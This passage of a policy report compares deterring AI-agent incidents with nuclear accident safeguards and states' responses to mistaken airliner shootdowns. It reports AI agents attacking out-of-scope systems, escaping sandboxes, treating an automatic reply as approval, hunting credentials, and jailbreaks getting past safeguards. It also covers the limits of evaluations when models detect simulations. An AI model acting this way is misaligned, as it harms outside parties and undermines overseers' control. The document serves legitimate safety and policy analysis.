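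AISI blames its own test design for part of this. The instructions for some runs wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The agents had a list of networks they could attack but no rules for using the internet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so better instructions alone would not have prevented all of the misbehaviour.

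If another country had promised to punish whoever was responsible for such crossings, it would have had to punish AISI, a British government institute that works on AI safety. AISI would also have had a strong defence under a negligence rule, since it says its settings were common practice in the field.

Evaluators have also underestimated what models can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier the same year, had failed every time.

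The forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, among them that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Still, AISI specialises in testing and had left open a route it did not know about. Developers who make such mistakes will underestimate their risk, and under the model of carelessness, deterring them takes a larger penalty.

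### Whether newer models cross fewer lines

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI put more effort into keeping its models within their instructions, and its published results appear to show a large effect. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards used in released products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

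AISI's tests of the same two models suggested the opposite. Help Net Security reports that, in a simulation of the internet, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

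Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test resembles a failure that the company already knew about and had strong reason to train against. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this looks like fixing known failures one at a time, and that Astra did only two to three times better than GPT-5.6 Sol in more realistic work settings. In one simulation of ordinary work, Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But flags for hunting for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

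GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks partly because it lacked the skill, and Astra's higher rate may reflect more ability as well as less restraint. Comparing the versions therefore doesn't separate the effect of developers' care from the effect of greater capability.

In its September tests, AISI compared Astra's behavior before and after rewriting the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. With the new instructions, Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally, so this simple precaution apparently lowered the rate. In any test of this kind, a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes it is acting on real systems. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results.

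The gain in ordinary work can be used to guess how much care reduces the risk. If care halves the risk in the worked example, from 10% to 5% a year, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion instead of $2.5 billion. If care cuts the risk to a third, $3 billion is enough. A company of OpenAI's size could pay these large penalties. If the AISI results are the better guide, the risk rises from one model to the next despite the added effort. A penalty may still make developers more careful than they would otherwise have been, but the number of crossings could go up.

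Evidence on misuse is more encouraging. AISI staff regularly look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. This shows that developers can make a model harder to abuse, but it is weaker evidence about agents that go wrong without anyone trying to make them.

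### Catching failures sooner

A careful developer can also reduce the damage from a crossing it fails to prevent. OpenAI believes the automatic checks around its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had these checks in July but did not apply them to the test.

OpenAI had tightened the security of its research systems by September, but on 20 September another agent got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The incident led to OpenAI's second pause. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this claim, which is reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

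If the allegation is accurate, the new safeguards shortened the time to detection from more than a week to a few minutes, but did not prevent an escape. The agent reached a chatbot and, so far as is known, damaged nothing. Faster detection is an improvement for a government that wants to protect its ports, even though the number of escapes may not have changed. Two hours would still have been long enough to do harm, given how quickly the agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in July.

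A penalty that depends on the harm done would reward a faster response, while a fixed penalty for every crossing would do so only if the response stopped the agent before the crossing.

### Cases that companies did not publish

The known incidents would not give the true rate even if they were perfectly understood. According to the California complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents by the time of the lawsuit, but had told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and may include minor cases or cases the company was still investigating. These allegations are also unproven, but if they are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents that OpenAI knew about. The complaint includes several cases involving Australian government websites, and Australia's prime minister has confirmed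 that an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

The worked example assumed that a careless developer had a 10% chance of one crossing a year, but counts like these suggest that a company may have dozens of small ones. Suppose it has 80 a year without care and 40 with it, and each has a 50% chance of being punished. Care that costs $100 million a year then pays for itself if the penalty exceeds $5 million per case. If outsiders learn of only a third of the cases and punish all of those, the penalty must exceed $7.5 million.

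Small penalties for frequent crossings are much easier to make believable than a $2.5 billion penalty for a rare one. A foreign government would also learn more about a developer from 80 cases a year than from one, because luck accounts for less of the total. But it would need an honest count and an agreed way of counting. The Hugging Face attack was one incident if the unit is the event, or 700 if the unit is the agent. Calculating a rate from either number would also require the total number of tests, which companies rarely disclose.

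Small penalties would also do less to prevent rare, serious crossings if these have different causes from minor ones. The incidents of 2026 came largely from agents trying to complete assigned tasks by forbidden means. A system that concealed its aims might cause few minor incidents before a major one, so a developer with a good record might wrongly conclude that its precautions were working.

A company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating their attack on its own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI's next clue would probably have been a call from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

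## How nuclear powers planned for accidental and unauthorised launches

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced in a televised address that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The third of the seven steps he listed in response was a warning that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The official text is in the CIA's *Presidential Statements Concerning Cuba Before the Discovery of the Missiles* (2005).

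Kennedy's warning during the Cuban missile crisis made no exception for a launch that Moscow had not ordered. It applied equally if a Soviet colonel panicked, a Cuban unit seized a launcher or the wiring failed. This made the Soviet government strictly liable, so American officials would have had to establish where the missile came from, but not who gave the order.

Kennedy's warning also meant that calling a missile Cuban would no longer protect Moscow. Soviet leaders had met that night, before he spoke, to guess what he would do. Notes of the meeting, printed with the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Protocol No. 59* (1962), record that one option in case of an American attack was to treat all the equipment as Cuban and have the Cubans declare that they would respond.

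Moscow could still decide how tightly to control its weapons, because Soviet troops guarded the warheads and stored them apart from the missiles. In September the defence ministry had drafted an order allowing the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On 27 October, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev was forbidden to use any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow.

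Malinovsky had already sent a similar ban on 22 October, before Kennedy gave his warning at about two in the morning on the 23rd, Moscow time. The dates therefore don't support crediting the warning for this ban. Soviet leaders had their own reasons not to let a general on a distant island start a nuclear war, and the warning at most strengthened those reasons.

The ban didn't cover conventional weapons. On the same day as Malinovsky's telegram, Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the battery responsible, but he held off, although nobody in Washington knew whether Moscow had given the order. This raises doubt about whether he would have carried out his much larger threat after a single stray missile.

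Kennedy worried about his own forces too. The United States had nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he thought the Soviet Union might strike the ones in Turkey if he attacked Cuba. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, a few hours before the address he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to send the crews a new order not to fire without his personal authorisation, even under attack. Nitze replied that the military chiefs thought their standing instructions were enough, and that under NATO's plans a Soviet nuclear attack would trigger the European Defense Plan, meaning nuclear war. Kennedy insisted, and within an hour the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had cabled that American custodians must destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them.

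### Time to find out what happened

Before the crisis, Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that an accident is rarely enough to start a war, because somebody also has to decide to go to war over it. The government most likely to do so is one that mistakes the accident for the start of an attack and believes it will do much better by striking first than by waiting. Accidents are therefore less dangerous when missiles can survive an attack, which gives leaders time to find out what happened, and when the side responsible has a reliable way to explain itself.

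By this reasoning, Kennedy's warning gave Moscow a reason to prevent a stray launch, but it also made any stray launch more dangerous. Soviet leaders would have expected a full American attack and might have decided to strike first.

In 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long message proposing a settlement. On 12 December the United States proposed a communications link between the capitals, and the two governments agreed on one in June 1963. The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters. *Hot Line Agreement* (1963) quotes the American proposal, under which the link was reserved for emergencies that did not need to be listed in advance. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the hotline's first use to the Six-Day War of 1967. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against using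 hackers to disrupt the American election, so the line can carry threats as well as explanations. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026 descends from the hotline.

### Locks on the weapons

A hotline helps after an accident, but to prevent one the United States put locks on its nuclear weapons, a form of denial applied to its own side. By 1960 it had placed many of these weapons with its NATO allies, often with only a few American soldiers guarding them. Kennedy and his national security adviser halted further deliveries until there were plans to lock the weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use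 them.

The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might have to do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single disturbed individual
- meet the legal requirement of American control
- stop American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

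Existing safeguards partly protected against a person acting alone. Guarding against the hardest case required weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, and these did not yet exist. Wiesner recommended an electromechanical lock for most weapons, which would open only with a preset number. For some bombs, a combination lock would cover the arming plug's socket. He expected installation to take until August 1964.

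These devices became known as permissive action links. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist's talk on their design, lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies as the people they guard against, and gives concern about allies as the original reason for them. It also quotes a weapons designer who suggested that bypassing one would be very difficult.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem with such locks in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they give the order and never work when they don't, but most measures that serve one aim harm the other. A code held only by the president prevents unauthorised use very well, but a strike on Washington could leave every weapon locked. Giving the code to commanders in the field solves that problem but brings back the danger of an unauthorised launch.

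American officials argued from the start over how locks on nuclear weapons would affect safety and readiness. A task force whose report is in the National Security Archive wanted the locks developed quickly, but feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone had authorised their use. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any one device could improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that any level of command could hold the combinations, even the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving them to the custodian would keep the weapons as ready as before, but would give up much of the protection.

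Missiles on American soil took longer to get locks. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off the decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles until they had a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force installed the locks but set the combination to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, an inspection that checked only whether the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

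### The agreement of 1971

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. State Department, 1971), which came into force the same day and has no end date. The table lists its main duties, with the nearest equivalent in the port case.

| Duty in the 1971 agreement | Equivalent for countries A and B |
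|---|---|
| Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as each side thinks necessary | A makes its companies seal off their test networks, to a standard that A chooses |
| Report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war | A tells B as soon as it knows that an agent has escaped |
| Make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it | The company shuts the agent down |
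| Report unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of war | B tells A when it finds an intruder in a sensitive network |
| Announce in advance missile launches beyond one's own territory towards the other side | A announces large hacking tests before they start |

The duty to report interference with warning systems needs the least change to cover AI agents. If an agent from one of the two countries got into the other's missile-warning network, and the intrusion was serious enough to risk war, the agreement as it stands would probably require a notification over the hotline.

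The 1971 agreement has no penalties or inspectors, and it doesn't promise forgiveness after an accident. Both sides kept thousands of missiles ready. The agreement relies on self-deterrence, since a nuclear war that began with a faulty Soviet missile would have destroyed the Soviet Union too. Self-deterrence is weak in the port case, so a similar agreement there would lack the motive that made the original easy to accept. No one can tell from the record how much the agreement helped, because there has been no accidental nuclear war before or since.

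### Why careful organisations still fail

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to compare two theories, because those forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. One theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, holds that in complex systems with little slack, small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw.

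Sagan found many near misses that fit Perrow's theory, several from the missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for take-off instead. Pilots who believed war had begun were heading for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear missiles when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop.

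Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Kennedy had promised to answer such an attack with full retaliation. Commanders learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Backups can add dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these aircraft caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but such an explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the evidence that it was an accident.

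Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned much. Commanders with careers to protect tended to blame individual operators, and secrecy kept reports from people who could have used them. This is evidence about p1, the earlier model's term for the risk that remains when a developer takes care. But his cases are near misses that did not lead to a nuclear explosion or a war, so a defender of the safeguards can say that they worked. Sagan replies that some of these incidents ended safely more through luck than design.

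### An Indian missile in Pakistan

At 6.43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defences detected a fast object over northern India. It turned towards Pakistan and crashed seven minutes later near the town of Mian Channu. It was an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with no live warhead. It damaged property but killed nobody.

Pakistan's military made the crash public on 10 March. India said nothing until the next day, when its defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it at once, and whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It demanded a joint investigation, but India refused and held its own. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers, now blaming the launch on their departure from standard procedures instead of a malfunction. Pakistan called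 the outcome inadequate and repeated its demand.

Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, said his country could have responded but had shown restraint. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. That suspicion was reasonable, because a single unarmed missile, fired at no particular target when the two countries were not in a crisis, makes little sense as an attack. Retaliating against a nuclear-armed neighbour would also have been very dangerous.

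The arrangements for handling accidents worked less well than Pakistan's judgement. Bloomberg also reported that India had not used the hotline between the two countries' military commanders. A 2007 agreement requires the countries to tell each other immediately about accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile was conventional.

Only the three officers were punished, by their own government, for carelessness. Pakistan's ability to do much more damage to India than B could do to A didn't prevent the lapse. Pakistan's restraint after a harmless crash is weak evidence of what a government would do if an accident killed hundreds of people or closed a port for six days.

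### From warheads to agents

A warhead does nothing until someone launches it, so Malinovsky could keep the Soviet weapons in Cuba from being used by sending a telegram that forbade it. An AI agent is useful only when it acts, so requiring a person to approve each step would remove most of its value. At one minute each, approving the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in would have taken about 290 hours. The practical equivalent of a permissive action link would cover only a few kinds of action, like the circuit breaker that trips when an agent contacts an outside address.

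Such a lock must also withstand attempts by the agent itself to get around it, a problem nuclear engineers never had with bombs. OpenAI's agents found a second way out after the company had closed the first. Feaver's dilemma has a commercial form too, because developers train agents to keep going until a task is done, and customers pay for that. When an agent goes too far, the loss falls mainly on other people, whereas the generals who resisted locks lived in the country that an accidental war would have destroyed.

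Ownership matters even more for the threat itself. Kennedy could address the government that owned the missiles and whose soldiers guarded them. Country B could copy his formula and announce that it will treat any break-in by an agent run from A as A's own act. This would be indirect deterrence, and A's ministers would need laws and inspectors to control the agents, whereas Moscow could cable orders to its soldiers. The formula also depends on knowing where an attack came from. Radar can trace a missile to Cuba, but an agent can attack through rented servers in a third country, and Hugging Face at first couldn't tell whose model had broken in.

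The duty to notify is easier to copy because it does not require anyone to punish an accident. But a government can report only what it knows, and in 1971 the two governments owned every weapon that the agreement covered. For a similar agreement on AI to work, A would also need a domestic law requiring the company to report to its government. In the port case, the company had known about the incident for a day when B's ambassador called.

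## How states responded to airliners shot down by mistake

Nobody died when the Indian missile came down in Pakistan. Armed forces have repeatedly shot down airliners, so states have a longer record of dealing with mistakes that killed many people. The table compares six cases. In four of them, the people who fired apparently mistook the airliner for a military aircraft or a missile. A stray missile from a Ukrainian exercise hit Siberia Airlines 1812, and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 flew into Russian air defences that were engaging drones.

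| Flight and who fired | Deaths | First official account | Time to admission | Compensation from the state | Sanctions | Prosecutions | Later changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, September 1983, Soviet fighter | 269 | An intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan | 5 days | None | Western bans on Soviet airline flights, for weeks | None | Treaty ban on weapons against airliners |
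| Iran Air 655, July 1988, American cruiser | 290 | The ship had shot down a fighter | Hours | $61.8 million in 1996 | None | None | New radar displays and operator tests planned |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, October 2001, Ukrainian missile unit | 78 | No Ukrainian missile could have reached the plane | About 9 days, in part | About $15 million | None | None, but the defence minister lost his post | Ukraine stopped live firing of such missiles for years |
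| Malaysia Airlines 17 (MH17), July 2014, missile launcher from Russia | 298 | Ukraine was to blame | None after 12 years | None | EU sanctions, mainly over the war | Three men convicted in absentia | International guidance on conflict zones |
| Ukraine International 752, January 2020, Iranian missile unit | 176 | Technical failure | 3 days | $150,000 a victim offered, no settlement between states | None mainly for the shootdown | Ten men convicted in Iran | New rule on investigations, binding from 2028 |
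| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024, Russian air defences | 38 | Bird strike | About 9½ months | Agreed in April 2026, sum undisclosed | None, but direct flights stopped | None known | European warning about Russian airspace |

The law on shooting down airliners dates mainly from the 1983 shootdown of Korean Air Lines 007, which strayed into Soviet airspace and was mistaken by the Soviet command for an American spy plane. The Soviet government admitted the shootdown on 6 September 1983 but insisted that the flight had been spying. It secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for about nine years.

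In May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, responded by adding Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. States must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and a state that intercepts one must not endanger the people on board. The article, which came into force in 1998, sets no penalty. It preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, but has no exception for honest mistakes.

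### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with Iran's air force. The crew wrongly labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. The radar system correctly showed it climbing, but had also reassigned its tracking number to a fighter 110 miles away. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about the old number, he heard that it was a fighter and was descending. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner left the ground.

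The Pentagon first announced that the USS Vincennes had shot down an F-14, and corrected itself within hours. President Reagan's statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) expressed deep regret but called the shootdown "a proper defensive action". His *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1988) placed the Vincennes in international waters. The ship was actually about four kilometres inside Iran's territorial waters, as Admiral William Crowe, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly acknowledged in 1992.

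Crowe had also told reporters that the airliner was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying slower than he had said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The US government admitted the killing almost at once but gave a false account of how it happened.

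No one on the ship was punished. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that Fogarty's panel had recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered it withdrawn. Carlucci and Crowe denied that the crew had been negligent and put much of the blame on Iran. Rogers later received a medal for his service as commanding officer.

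Eight days after the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Reagan offered the victims' families compensation *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without legal liability. The legal scholar Andreas Lowenfeld objected in 1989 that the United States owed compensation regardless of fault, as it had argued when other countries shot down airliners. He stressed that this strict liability implied no condemnation.

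Iran wanted the attack condemned, but the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, unanimously expressed only "deep distress". Iran was also unhappy with the International Civil Aviation Organization's response, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), and in May 1989 it sued at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. According to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, the two governments announced in August 1994, a month before the hearing on that question, that they were negotiating, and they dropped the case in February 1996.

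Under the *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million. The heirs of 248 Iranian victims, who had waited more than seven years, received $61.8 million, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The remaining $70 million settled financial claims before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), the body in The Hague that handles disputes left over from the 1979 revolution. The United States repeated its regret but admitted no liability, and both governments declared that the settlement set no precedent.

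### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where separatists backed by Russia were fighting the Ukrainian army. Investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. The crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft. That evening President Putin blamed the country where the plane crashed, and Russia's military later suggested that a Ukrainian fighter or Buk was responsible. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have set up an international tribunal.

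Two weeks after MH17 was shot down, the EU cut Russian state banks off from its capital markets, banned arms trade with Russia and restricted exports of oil technology. The 298 deaths clearly hurried these measures, since the EU had until then mostly sanctioned individuals. But the United States had imposed restrictions on Russian banks and energy companies on 16 July, the day before the shootdown. In March 2015, EU leaders tied the lifting of the main sanctions to the Minsk ceasefire agreements. Russia could therefore have had them lifted without admitting anything about MH17, and an admission would not have removed them.

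In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence to life imprisonment for their part in shooting down Flight MH17, and acquitted a third Russian. It found that those who launched the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but that this was no defence. Soldiers of a state may lawfully attack military targets, but the defendants were not entitled to that protection, partly because Russia denied that they belonged to its forces. None of the three convicted men has served any of the Dutch sentence.

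Two international bodies ruled against Russia itself in 2025. One was ICAO's Council, made up of 36 member states, which decided in May that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. It was the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between states. In June it ordered Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands, which had brought the case over MH17. Russia didn't answer their request for talks and appealed to the ICJ in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU renews MH17 justice call as Russia contests reparations years later*.

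In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile without deciding who had fired it. The judges found that nobody had properly checked whether the target was military, which is close to a finding of negligence. They also found that Russia had added to the relatives' suffering by denying its involvement and failing to investigate. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a court treating denial as a wrong in itself.

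Russia still denies responsibility for shooting down MH17. Its foreign ministry claims that Ukrainian forces shot the airliner down, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Russia left the ICAO proceedings in 2024 and doesn't recognise either ruling, according to *МИД России*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which adds that the ICJ cannot directly enforce its judgments. Russia filed its written case at the ICJ on 29 June 2026.

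### Whether denial cost more than the accident

At first sight, states seem to punish the denial of a mistaken shootdown more than the shootdown itself. Within days, the United States, Ukraine and Iran each admitted at least part of what they had done, and none faced sanctions for the shootdown. Russia, which never admitted shooting down MH17, has faced sanctions, a criminal trial and two international rulings against it.

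Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 is a better test because the same government first denied responsibility and then accepted it. On 25 December 2024 the airliner was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when a missile damaged it. The crew flew across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where the plane crashed. Of the 67 people on board, 29 survived. Russian officials initially suggested a bird strike, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow admitted to the shooting down of the Azerbaijani plane*. Within days, Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president for an incident in Russian airspace, but he acknowledged Russia's responsibility only in October 2025.

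Relations between Russia and Azerbaijan, usually close, suffered what OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* calls an unprecedented downturn. In April 2026, six months after its admission, Russia agreed to pay compensation. In July, Azerbaijan announced that direct flights would soon resume, according to The Moscow Times' *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash* (2026). Azerbaijan had resented the denial at least as much as the missile. It relented after receiving an admission and a promise of money, even though Putin partly blamed Ukrainian drones and no Russian is known to have faced trial. The order of events doesn't show whether the admission or the money mattered more.

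Iran's experience suggests that admitting a mistake is not enough to settle the dispute. After three days of denial, Iran acknowledged that its forces had shot down Ukraine International 752, and it later convicted ten members of its armed forces. It also offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain wanted a negotiated settlement and an investigation that Iran didn't control, and they are still pursuing Iran before ICAO and the ICJ. In March 2026 they filed a joint reply to Iran's challenge to ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Fakty's *Сбитие самолета МАУ* (2026).

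Many of the flight bans over Korean Air Lines 007 began after Moscow had admitted shooting it down, so other governments were reacting both to the killing and to Moscow's defence of it. Washington's false statements about Iran Air 655 brought no sanctions. Governments seem to have objected most when the responsible state would neither accept blame nor settle with the victims' countries.

A government deciding whether to confess has less reason to do so than the rulings on MH17 suggest. Russia has paid no reparations in 12 years, and most of the sanctions against it would have continued even if it had confessed. Offering a lighter penalty for honesty works only if governments that admit what happened actually receive one.

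### Who paid, and to whom

Power explains some of the difference in treatment. Reagan called the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner a crime against humanity, but called his own navy's attack on the Iranian one an act of defence. The United States, like the Soviet Union, could veto any Security Council resolution against it. The two militaries' conduct also differed. Soviet air defences had followed the Korean airliner for about two hours, while the crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to decide during a gun battle. A punisher that considered only carelessness might also have treated the Soviet case more harshly.

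Relative power does not explain which states eventually paid compensation. The Soviet Union paid nothing for the Korean airliner, but the United States paid Iran, a much weaker adversary. Under agreements with Russia and Israel, Ukraine paid $200,000 for each victim of Siberia Airlines 1812 without accepting legal liability. Ukraine was weaker than Russia, but it also had good relations with both countries at the time.

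Russia has agreed to pay Azerbaijan but refuses to talk to Australia and the Netherlands, which support Ukraine in the war. The April agreement describes Russia and Azerbaijan as allies, according to Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026). Losing that relationship would have hurt Russia more than paying. A country that wants compensation for an unintended crossing may therefore do better if it has something the other government wants to keep, and Country B's best threat may be to end good relations.

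The compensation states paid was too small to have deterred anyone. The United States paid about $249,000 for each Iran Air 655 victim it covered, which would have come to roughly $72 million for all 290 people killed. Governments keep air-defence systems worth far more than that ready to fire, and the possible cost of compensation did not make them hesitate.

### Whether crews became more careful

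The United States planned changes after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, although nobody had punished it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted to modify the displays that show approaching targets and to test operators' psychological readiness for combat. The Navy has not shot down an airliner since. But in December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The fighter's two crew members survived.

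The Soviet Union may have become more cautious after 1983. In May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a small plane from Helsinki to the edge of Red Square. Soviet fighters found him but didn't fire. Commanders reportedly had orders, issued after the Korean airliner was shot down, not to attack civilian aircraft without approval from the top. Such orders would be a real change in procedure, although a slow propeller plane was also less alarming than a jet near a missile base.

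Russia's later record suggests the opposite. Ten years after MH17, Russian air defences hit another airliner, although Russia was under heavy sanctions and a Dutch court had handed down life sentences over MH17. But the sanctions were mostly for the war, the convicted men were not in custody, and nobody has publicly identified and tried the crew that launched the missile. This punishment did not prevent a similar mistake, but the case does not show whether a penalty for the shootdown itself would have.

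Self-deterrence didn't prevent Iran from shooting down the airliner. Fakty reported that 81 of the 176 people killed, or 46%, were Iranian citizens. That share is well above the 12.5% threshold in the earlier worked example.

Several of these disasters happened because a government had decided earlier, in calmer conditions, to let airliners fly near fighting. Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. ICAO then set up a task force and published a manual for assessing risks over conflict zones. Iran still left Tehran's airport open in January 2020, a few hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, and Grozny's airport was receiving flights during a drone attack in 2024. Guidance alone had not led either government to close its airspace in time.

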